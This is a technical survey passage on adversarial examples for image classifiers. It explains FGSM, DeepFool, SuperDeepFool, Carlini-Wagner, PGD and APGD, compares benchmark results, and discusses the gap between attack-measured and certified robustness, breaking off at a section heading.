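# Adversarial Examples, Adversarial Training with Projected Gradient Descent, and the Gap between Measured and Proven Robustness

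## Adversarial examples and the two ways to measure robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Typically, the input is a photograph, and the altered copy looks the same to a person but the model assigns it to a different class. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, but the problem is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier attacks on email spam filters. Researchers measure a model's robustness either by running an attack that searches for adversarial examples and reporting how often it finds one, or by trying to prove that none exists. The two methods often give very different numbers for the same model.

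### Scores, margins and losses

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of brightness values, usually rescaled from the steps 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1. It computes one score for each class (also called a logit) and predicts the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class and z stands for the scores, then

margin(x) = z_y(x) − the highest z_j(x) among the other classes j.

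The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong, so an attacker tries to push the margin below zero.

Training uses a loss L, a single number that is large when the scores favour the wrong class. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_y)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes. With only two classes this equals log(1 + exp(−margin)), so a margin of 5 gives a loss of 0.007, a margin of 0 gives 0.69, and a margin of −5 gives just over 5. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can just as easily compute the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. This gradient has one entry per brightness value, giving the rate at which the loss rises when that value rises. Most attacks depend on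 it, although ordinary training does not use it.

Research on adversarial examples repeatedly uses three image collections. MNIST contains 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and 10,000 of them are for testing. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The benchmark version of ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

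### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested the seemingly safe assumption that a network which classifies an image correctly also correctly classifies every image very close to it. For an image x and a chosen wrong class, they looked for the shortest change r, in Euclidean length, that makes the network output that class on x + r while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they used a standard optimiser (L-BFGS) to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong class, and searched over the weighting.

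They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labeled them "ostrich". The changes averaged 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two steps out of 255.

Random noise has no comparable effect. One of their MNIST networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, misclassified every training image after adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused it no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused 5%. Images altered to fool one network also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% across pairs of MNIST models, so the errors were hard to attribute to a quirk of a single training run.

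### The linear account

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare pockets in a highly nonlinear function. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. When a linear function has many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output.

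Take a single linear score, w·x, the sum of each input value times its weight. Add a change δ, and the score moves by w·δ. Suppose no entry of δ may exceed ε in size. The best an attacker can do is to raise each value by ε where the weight is positive and lower it by ε where the weight is negative. Every term of the sum then has the same sign, and the score moves by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|),

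or ε times n times the mean absolute weight. The limit on each value stays fixed while the total grows with the number of values.

For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. With ε = 8/255, the usual limit on this dataset, ε times n is about 96. Changing each value by at most about 3% of the brightness range can thus move the score by about 96 times the mean absolute weight. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the terms would cancel. For weights of equal size, the typical shift would be ε times the square root of n, or about 1.7 times the size of one weight. This is why the noise in the MNIST experiment had so little effect. The same arithmetic applies to the margin between two classes, because the margin is the difference between two linear scores.

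Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) that the factor of 96 overstates how vulnerability grows with image size. Engineers normally start training with weights whose typical size shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit. Vulnerability grows like n times the typical weight, which is √n. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, which on this reckoning makes the model 7 times as vulnerable at the same ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root law for a wide class of networks before training, and found in experiments that it persisted after training unless they regularised strongly.

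### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss is roughly so: L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL·δ. The gradient now plays the part that the weights played above, and the same reasoning gives the best change at once:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one backpropagation pass, and to first order it raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For logistic regression, a two-class linear model, it gives exactly the worst possible change.

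Goodfellow and colleagues showed that this crude method works well. A logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original digits and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 is large, since it lets each pixel change by a quarter of the brightness range. They justified it on the ground that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and people can easily read the altered digits. Training the maxout network on digits with random noise of the same size only reduced its error on the altered digits to 86.2%.

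Despite this success, the linear account is false if taken literally. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight path from an image to its FGSM version and found that it crosses many of the linear pieces that make up such a network, more than a path in a random direction does. The paper treats this finding as a refutation, but a path can cross many pieces while the slope changes little from one to the next, and the theory for untrained networks suggests that this is what happens. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves the claim in its title by showing that most such networks behave almost linearly over large regions, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to deeper networks with random weights. These results do not cover trained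 networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) states that no explanation is widely accepted, and proposes that adversarial examples arise because networks store more features than they have neurons and the overlapping features interfere. The linear account is best read as an explanation of why gradients are so useful to an attacker, but it does not explain why the gradients of trained networks point where they do.

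### Threat models and budgets

A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies what the attacker may do. An attacker free to change everything could replace a picture of a ship with a picture of a frog. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask that every defence come with a threat model that specifies the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any error or to make the model predict a particular wrong class. The attacker is usually assumed to have white-box access, which includes the model's parameters and gradients. This assumption follows the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or less.

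Capabilities come down to a measure of size and a budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is its largest single entry; the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the field's main leaderboard, use these budgets:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | none |

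*VanillaBench* (2026) still used both CIFAR-10 budgets. On MNIST, researchers commonly set ℓ∞ limits of 0.1 or 0.3. The two norms permit different kinds of changes. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ2 budget allows an attacker to change a single value by half its range if the other values stay the same.

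The budgets are small enough that the correct label should not change. Carlini and colleagues concede that they are also artificial, since someone disguising malware has no reason to keep the change small. They defend the convention by arguing that a model that fails against these simple attackers will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

Once the threat model is set, a researcher can ask how far an image is from its nearest adversarial example, or whether one exists within the budget. The DeepFool attack addresses the first question by approximating the smallest change that moves the image across a decision boundary. The standard tool for the second is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and returns to the allowed set after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes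 FGSM as the one-step version of PGD.

### The inequality

For a given test image, let m be the lowest margin that any change within the budget produces. The model is robust on this image if m is positive. Its true robust accuracy is the share of test images with positive m.

Nobody can compute m exactly for a large network. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it in general without running times that explode as the network grows. An attack tries some changes and reports the lowest margin it found, which can only be equal to m or above it. A proof works from the other side and computes a number that m cannot fall below. So there are three possible outcomes for an image that the model classifies correctly. If the attack finds a negative margin, the model is not robust there, and one altered image settles it. If the proof gives a positive bound, the model is robust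 there against every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has invented. Otherwise the image is undecided. Counting over the test set gives

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack.

The difference between the two outer numbers is the share of undecided images. (Some methods replace the proof with a statistical bound that holds with high confidence; the inequality then holds with the same confidence.)

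A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because it checks only a few points in a space of thousands of dimensions. It may miss an error elsewhere, or follow gradients that mislead the search. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) contrast this with ordinary testing. Test error on unaltered images is an unbiased estimate that becomes more precise with more images, whereas error under attack is biased in the model's favour, and only a better attack can reduce that bias. The bias can be very large. A denoising defence for ImageNet had 75% accuracy under its original evaluation, but their stronger attack reduced it to 0%. Failed attacks are still evidence of robustness, and the harder and more cleverly the attackers tried, the stronger that evidence is, but they can't guarantee it.

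A proof of robustness can fail even when the model is robust. Most proof methods enclose the network's possible outputs in a larger, simpler set and check whether that set contains a wrong answer. If it does, the proof fails, even though that answer may be one that no allowed input produces. *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, for a model trained on MNIST, one bounding method certified no images at any ε tested, while tighter methods certified many of the same model's predictions.

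For small enough networks, measured and proven robustness can be equal. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) used an exact solver on an MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the rest, so the true robust accuracy was 95.62%. However, an exact solver that reaches its time limit leaves images undecided, as any other method can.

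The gap between measured and proven robustness depends on training as much as on the solver. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained two CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture for the 8/255 budget. They trained the first so that proofs would succeed, and proved it robust on 35.84% of test images. Under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that serves as the standard test, it classified 36.69% correctly, so less than one percentage point is undecided. They trained the second only on adversarial examples. It scored higher under AutoAttack (41.99%) and on unaltered images (73.55%, against 53.69% for the first), but they could not prove it robust on any of the first ten test images, allowing 1,000 seconds for each.

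## How DeepFool finds the smallest change that causes an error

A minimum-norm attack seeks the nearest adversarial example, while a fixed-budget attack searches within a set perturbation budget. Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS search was a minimum-norm attack, but it took several seconds even for a tiny image. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proposed a much faster approximation, which starts from an exact formula for the smallest change that makes a linear classifier err.

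### Projecting onto a flat boundary, repeatedly

Take a classifier with two classes that computes a single number f(x) and predicts one class when f is positive and the other when it is negative. If f is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, the points where f equals zero form a flat boundary: a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in general. The shortest way to it runs perpendicular to it, which is the direction of w. Moving by −t·w lowers f by t‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w, so f reaches zero when t = f(x)/‖w‖². The smallest change is therefore

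r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖², with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

The decision boundary of a deep network is curved, so DeepFool approximates f near the current point by its tangent, f(x) + ∇f(x)·r, and applies the same formula with the gradient ∇f(x) in place of w. It moves to the resulting point and repeats the process from there until the predicted class changes. The sum of the steps is the perturbation. In one dimension, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

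A small example shows both DeepFool's speed and its flaw. Let f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, which is zero on an ellipse and positive outside it, and let the starting point be (2, 2). The gradient is (2x₁, 8x₂).

| Steps taken | Point | f | Gradient | Distance from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 16 | (4, 16) | 0 |
| 1 | (1.765, 1.059) | 3.599 | (3.53, 8.47) | 0.970 |
| 2 | (1.614, 0.697) | 0.547 | (3.23, 5.57) | 1.359 |
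| 3 | (1.571, 0.623) | 0.023 | (3.14, 4.99) | 1.442 |
| 4 | (1.569, 0.620) | 0.00005 | (3.14, 4.96) | 1.446 |

After four steps the point is effectively on the boundary, 1.446 from the start. The boundary point nearest the start is (1.386, 0.721), which is 1.419 away, so DeepFool's change is about 2% too long. The first step covers two thirds of the distance and follows the gradient at (2, 2), which points too steeply along x₂. The later steps turn as the gradient turns, but each takes the shortest way to the boundary from the current point, without minimizing the total distance from (2, 2). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the minimum.

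The example also shows why DeepFool has to overshoot slightly at the end. This f curves upwards, so every tangent lies below it, and the steps bring f closer to zero without ever making it negative. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total change by 1.02, which here moves the point to (1.561, 0.592), where f is −0.16 and the class has changed.

### Many classes and other norms

With more than two classes, each rival class k has its own boundary with the current class c, where the two scores are equal. DeepFool linearises all of these boundaries at the current point. The distance to the boundary with class k is then

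|z_k − z_c| / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_c‖,

and DeepFool steps towards whichever boundary is nearest. This need not be the boundary with the runner-up. If the runner-up is 1 point behind and the gradient difference has length 0.5, its boundary is 2 away. A class that is 3 points behind with a gradient difference of length 6 is only 0.5 away. The attacker has no say in which wrong class results, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack code, lists this as a difference from most other attacks.

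For other norms, only the projection changes. In ℓ∞, the smallest ε that reaches the decision boundary of a linear score f is |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the step for positive f is −f(x)/‖w‖₁ · sign(w). With two classes, FGSM steps in the same direction, but DeepFool computes the step size from the score and recomputes the direction after each step.

### What the 2015 experiments measured

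To compare networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image and averaged over the test set D:

average robustness = (1/|D|) Σ ‖r(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂.

A value of 0.02 means that a change 2% as long as the image was enough on average. They computed it with DeepFool, FGSM and L-BFGS:

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS | Time per image (same order) |
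|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 110 ms, 20 ms, over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 50 ms, 10 ms, over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 1,100 ms, 180 ms, over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 | 220 ms, 50 ms, over 7 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | not run | 510 ms, 50 ms |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | not run | 800 ms, 80 ms |

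The ImageNet times were measured on a graphics card and the others on a laptop. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. It found slightly smaller changes than L-BFGS in a small fraction of the time. For GoogLeNet, a change with about one five-hundredth of the image's norm was enough to cause an error.

The table overstates DeepFool's advantage over FGSM because it measures changes in the ℓ2 norm, while FGSM is built for ℓ∞. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both attacks in ℓ∞ on the four smaller networks, FGSM's changes were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's, compared with three to five times in ℓ2. They also used one ε for FGSM across the whole dataset, the smallest that caused errors on 90% of images, so easily fooled images received larger changes than they needed.

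The researchers then trained each of the four smaller networks for five more passes through the data, using only images altered by either DeepFool or FGSM. With DeepFool's images, average robustness rose by about 50% on MNIST and about 40% for the Network in Network model. With FGSM's images, it sometimes fell. Accuracy on unaltered images followed the same pattern. The Network in Network model's test error fell from 11.5% to 11.2% after DeepFool training but rose to 21.2% after FGSM training.

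Their explanation was that FGSM's changes were too large, and they tested it by multiplying DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and by 3 before training. Robustness fell as the multiplier rose. In one of their examples, magnifying the perturbation turns a handwritten 1 into a plausible 7, so a network trained on such images with the old label learns something false. The experiment is good evidence that the size of the perturbation matters. The evidence that the networks became robust is weaker, because they made the altered images once, reused them for all five training passes, and measured the gain with DeepFool, the attack that had produced those images.

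### Where DeepFool misses the minimum

The shortest change that causes an error ends exactly on the boundary and meets it at a right angle. If it met the boundary at a slant, moving its end point along the boundary would shorten it. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), the last of whom co-invented DeepFool, checked DeepFool's output for both properties and found that it often had neither.

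In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of DeepFool's perturbations still fooled a ResNet-18 network until they were shrunk by about 10%. Almost any shrinking would undo a perturbation that ended on the boundary, and DeepFool's deliberate overshoot accounts for only 2%. DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, which can lie well inside the wrong region.

The angles were worse. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary should be 1. It averaged 0.89 on the small LeNet network, but 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on the larger WideResNet-28-10. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees, so the perturbation runs nearly along the boundary. In the ellipse example, the angle is only 15 degrees, so the excess length is small.

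SuperDeepFool adds a correction. Once DeepFool has reached a point x beyond the boundary, let r = x − x₀ be the total change from the original image x₀, and let n be the gradient at x scaled to length 1. SuperDeepFool keeps only the part of r that lies along n:

r ← (r·n) n.

The correction starts again from x₀ in the direction perpendicular to the boundary that DeepFool found. If the new point falls short of the boundary, DeepFool runs again from there. On the ellipse, the correction shortens the change from 1.446 to 1.396, which leaves the point just outside the ellipse. Two more DeepFool steps return it to the boundary at a distance of 1.433, and another round reduces the distance to 1.425. The true minimum is 1.419.

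Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of alternating the two operations and found that it worked best to run DeepFool until it found an error and then project once. On one CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the median ℓ2 distance from 0.15 to 0.10 but raised the number of gradients per image from 14 to 32. The average cosine rose to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on WideResNet-28-10, still well short of the value of 1 that would mean the perturbation met the boundary at a right angle.

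### The Carlini-Wagner attack and its successors

Other researchers treated the search as a problem for a general optimiser. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the weighted sum that Szegedy and colleagues had minimised and replaced the cross-entropy loss with a difference of scores. For a chosen wrong class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

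‖δ‖² + c · max(highest score among the other classes − z_t, 0).

The second term becomes zero once class t has the highest score, and the optimiser then only has to shorten δ. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes each as (tanh(v) + 1)/2 and optimises v, which can take any value. If the constant c is too small, the optimiser stays close to the original image and never causes an error. If c is too large, the change it finds is longer than necessary. The attack therefore runs a full optimisation for each of a series of values of c.

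Carlini and Wagner reported that their attack needed smaller changes than earlier attacks in every comparison on ordinary networks. They made one ImageNet network, Inception v3, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a single step out of 255. Their attack succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They always attacked chosen target classes. They regarded an untargeted attack as a quicker and often less accurate substitute for trying every target and keeping the closest result.

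Later attacks tried to avoid the search over c. DDN keeps the altered image at a set distance from the original, and reduces that distance after each success and increases it after each failure. FMN extends the idea to other norms. FAB follows DeepFool in projecting onto linearised boundaries but also pulls each step back towards the original image. ALMA uses an augmented Lagrangian, an optimisation technique that adjusts the weight on misclassification as it goes. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared all of them on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and an adversarially trained ImageNet network:

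| Attack | CIFAR-10: median ℓ2 distance | Gradients | ImageNet: median ℓ2 distance | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 1.36 | 34 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 | 90,000 | 1.17 | 52,000 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 100 | 0.81 | 900 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.85 | 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 0.80 | 49 |

On the CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's median distance is almost three times SuperDeepFool's. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, DeepFool would leave more than half the images apparently robust, although another attack causes errors on more than half of them. The newer attacks differ little in distance but greatly in computation. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, ALMA found a smaller median distance than SuperDeepFool (1.26 against 1.37), but used 1,000 gradients to SuperDeepFool's 52. DeepFool's median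 distance on that network was 5.31.

### Accuracy at every distance

A minimum-norm attack assigns each test image a distance, which is zero if the model already gets the image wrong. The robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε. As Carlini and colleagues point out, sorting the distances from a single run gives the accuracy at every budget. A fixed-budget attack can produce the same accuracies by searching for the smallest budget at which it succeeds on each image.

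The curve starts at clean accuracy and should fall to zero, because an attacker with no limit can turn any image into another. If it levels off above zero, the attack is failing. On the MNIST network just mentioned, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the model on fewer than 5% of images, so its curve would stay near the top at every budget. SuperDeepFool and ALMA fooled the same model on every image. A reader who saw only 95% accuracy at one budget could not have told whether the model was robust or the attack was failing.

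Accuracy at a single budget also doesn't show how fast accuracy falls at larger ones. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on SuperDeepFool's examples and compared it with one trained on DDN's. Under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, their network's accuracy was only about 0.6% higher. But the median distance SuperDeepFool needed to fool it was 1.01, compared with 0.73 for the other network.

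Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, used these curves to compare the attacks themselves. They ran 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For every image they kept the smallest distance that any attack had found, and drew the resulting curve as the best known. If A is the area under an attack's curve, A* the area under the best-known curve, and B the clean accuracy times the distance at which the best-known curve reaches zero, then

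optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*).

An attack that matches the best known distance on every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within that range scores 0.

On CIFAR-10, DDN scored 92.9% in the ℓ2 norm, and two implementations of DeepFool scored 40.6% and 32.3%, among the worst results. In ℓ∞, DeepFool's 46.8% was below even FGSM's 62.9%. This reverses the 2015 result, probably because Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest successful ε for each image instead of giving FGSM one ε for all. The Carlini-Wagner attack also did badly in ℓ∞ (62.5%), but they had to cut its search short to stay within the limit of 2,000 passes. By default, it runs 10,000 steps for each of several values of c. The best ℓ∞ attacks were versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, but with a search over budgets it measured distances better than attacks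 designed to measure them.

Some of the scores reflect the code more than the algorithm. APGD's original implementation scored 90.9% in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). Another library's version scored about 26% because its default of five restarts used up the allowance. AttackBench did not include SuperDeepFool, so the evidence that SuperDeepFool beats the other attacks comes from its inventors.

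The same curves can change which model looks more robust. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together and the other against ℓ∞ changes only. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack left the first with 58.9% accuracy and the second with 71.1%. At larger budgets the first was more accurate, and the area under its whole curve was slightly larger. As they varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Curves crossed beyond the usual budget much less often in ℓ∞, where they observed only one pair of models whose curves did so.

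Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by area to avoid choosing a budget. Using the area still involves a choice, because it gives weight to large changes that a person might notice. The area also depends on clean accuracy, so *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) advises against comparing raw areas across models with different clean accuracies. Two models can have equal areas when one is better against small changes and the other against large ones, so the curve is more informative than any single number taken from it.

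Like any accuracy measured under attack, these curves are upper bounds, and better attacks can lower them. Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks and measured 15.5% accuracy for one ImageNet network at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. In ℓ∞, where researchers have tuned attacks most heavily, the combination was on average 0.2 points weaker than AutoAttack. They suggest rejecting a new model early if an attack that needs little compute puts its curve below an established model's. That is safe only relative to the attacks used so far, because a stronger attack could still lower the established model's curve.

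## How projected gradient descent searches a fixed budget

Most benchmarks set the budget in advance, so an attacker doesn't need the nearest adversarial example. Any error within the budget will do. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for one by trying to solve

maximise L(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The attack uses the loss L in place of the error because a prediction is either right or wrong, so its correctness has no useful gradient. But the loss is an imperfect substitute. A cross-entropy loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct prediction, because the correct class then has a probability above one half. With ten classes, however, the prediction can still be correct at a loss of almost log 10 (about 2.3), so an attack can raise the loss considerably without causing an error.

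### The update

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced PGD's forerunner, the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM with a small step and clips the pixel values after each one. It moved every pixel by 1 out of 255 per step. For a budget of 8/255 it took 10 steps, slightly more than the number needed to reach the edge of the budget. Mądry and colleagues treated this as projected gradient descent on the negative loss, a standard method of constrained optimisation, and started it from a random point in the allowed set. In ℓ∞, each step is

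δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ)), −ε, ε),

where α is the step size. A second clip then keeps x + δ between 0 and 1.

As in FGSM, the sign of the gradient gives the steepest step under the L∞ norm, because this step moves every input coordinate by the full step size in the direction that increases the loss.

In ℓ2, the steepest step of length α is α · g/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the loss at the current point. A small change s raises the loss by about g·s, which by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality is at most ‖g‖₂‖s‖₂, with equality only when s points along g. If δ is longer than ε after the step, the attack multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂, which returns it to the surface of the ball. For a gradient of (4, 0.1), the ℓ∞ step moves both coordinates by α, while the ℓ2 step moves the first by almost α and the second by only 0.025α.

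Both versions discard the length of the gradient, so α alone sets how far each step moves. Mądry and colleagues used sign steps because this makes α easier to choose.

### A worked example

Take an input with only two values, a budget of ε = 1 and no pixel limits, and let

L = δ₁ + δ₂ − 3δ₁δ₂, with gradient (1 − 3δ₂, 1 − 3δ₁).

Suppose the model makes an error exactly when L exceeds 1. At the origin the loss is 0 and the gradient is (1, 1). FGSM moves to the corner (1, 1), where the linear approximation gives a loss of 2. The actual loss there is −1, lower than at the start.

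PGD with a step of 0.25 does a little better. From the origin it moves to (0.25, 0.25), where the loss is 0.31 and both gradient entries are still positive. It continues to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.25 and both entries are negative, so the next step leads back to (0.25, 0.25). The attack then alternates between these two points forever. Smaller steps would not help from this start, because the two coordinates would stay equal and the loss along that diagonal never exceeds 1/3.

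From (0.2, 0), the same attack finds the maximum:

| Steps taken | Point | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0) | 0.20 | (1, 0.4) |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.25) | 0.36 | (0.25, −0.35) |
| 2 | (0.70, 0) | 0.70 | (1, −1.1) |
| 3 | (0.95, −0.25) | 1.41 | (1.75, −1.85) |
| 4 | (1, −0.50) | 2.00 | (2.5, −2) |
| 5 | (1, −0.75) | 2.50 | (3.25, −2) |
| 6 | (1, −1) | 3.00 | (4, −2) |

After one step, the first coordinate is above 1/3 and the second is below it, so the gradient entries have opposite signs and move the coordinates apart. The fourth step would take the first coordinate to 1.20, but the projection returns it to 1. At (1, −1), both gradient entries still point out of the square, so the attack stays there.

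The opposite corner, (−1, 1), also has a loss of 3, and PGD reaches it from a start at (0, 0.2). If the attacker draws the start uniformly from the square, PGD reaches one of these two corners about 88% of the time and otherwise ends in a cycle. Three independent starts all fail only about 0.2% of the time. With a step of 0.05, a single random start fails about 2.5% of the time.

### Steps and starts

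The step size and the number of steps together limit how far PGD can travel. Crossing the allowed set from one side to the other takes 2ε/α steps. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01, which cover 0.4 of the 0.6 needed. Longer runs and extra starts both found more errors on a network they had trained on PGD examples, lowering its robust accuracy:

| | 1 start | 20 starts |
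|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Using 20 starts lowered accuracy twice as much as the longer run did, but it required 20 times as many gradients, while the longer run required only 2.5 times as many. On CIFAR-10, with a step size of 2/255, increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, and other settings made little further difference.

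When the attack is run from several starting points, an image counts as robust only if every run fails, as *ME-Net* (2019) specifies for its own tests. Adding starts may therefore lower the measured accuracy but cannot raise it.

No step size is best for every network. *ME-Net* tried three sizes and found that the smallest, 2/255, made the attack strongest against both its own defence and Mądry and colleagues' training method. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), however, the model did worse against steps of 0.01 than against steps of 0.007. A common compromise is ε/4. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses this size for 20 steps with random starts and three restarts, and keeps the worst result for each image.

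With a fixed step size, each step depends only on the current point, so a run that returns to an earlier point repeats the same cycle from then on. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that this happens often on adversarially trained networks. Unlike the cycle in the example above, the cycles they found always lay on the boundary of the allowed set. In two dimensions, one coordinate stays at its limit while the other jumps back and forth across the best position. On one CIFAR-10 image, a run took 845 steps before it began alternating between two points.

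Doldo and colleagues avoided computing up to 96% of the gradients by stopping each run at the first repeated point, and the measured accuracy did not change. But on two of their 12 networks they avoided less than 2%, because few runs repeated a point within the limit of 1,000 steps. When PGD caused an error, it took a median of two or three steps. Long runs and restarts therefore matter only for the minority of images on which errors are hard to find.

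Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss soon levels off, so taking many steps doesn't by itself make an attack strong. Their variant, APGD, starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. It also uses momentum, which carries part of each move into the next.

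APGD has a small advantage over fixed-step PGD. Across 43 networks, Croce and Hein found an average accuracy of 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the best of their fixed-step versions. Doldo and colleagues dispute this advantage. On one CIFAR-10 network, they measured 69.35% accuracy under APGD and 62.02% under fixed-step PGD, with a limit of 500 steps for each. But Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% under APGD on the same network, with the same loss and only 100 steps, so the 69.35% probably reflects a problem with how Doldo and colleagues ran APGD.

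### The choice of loss

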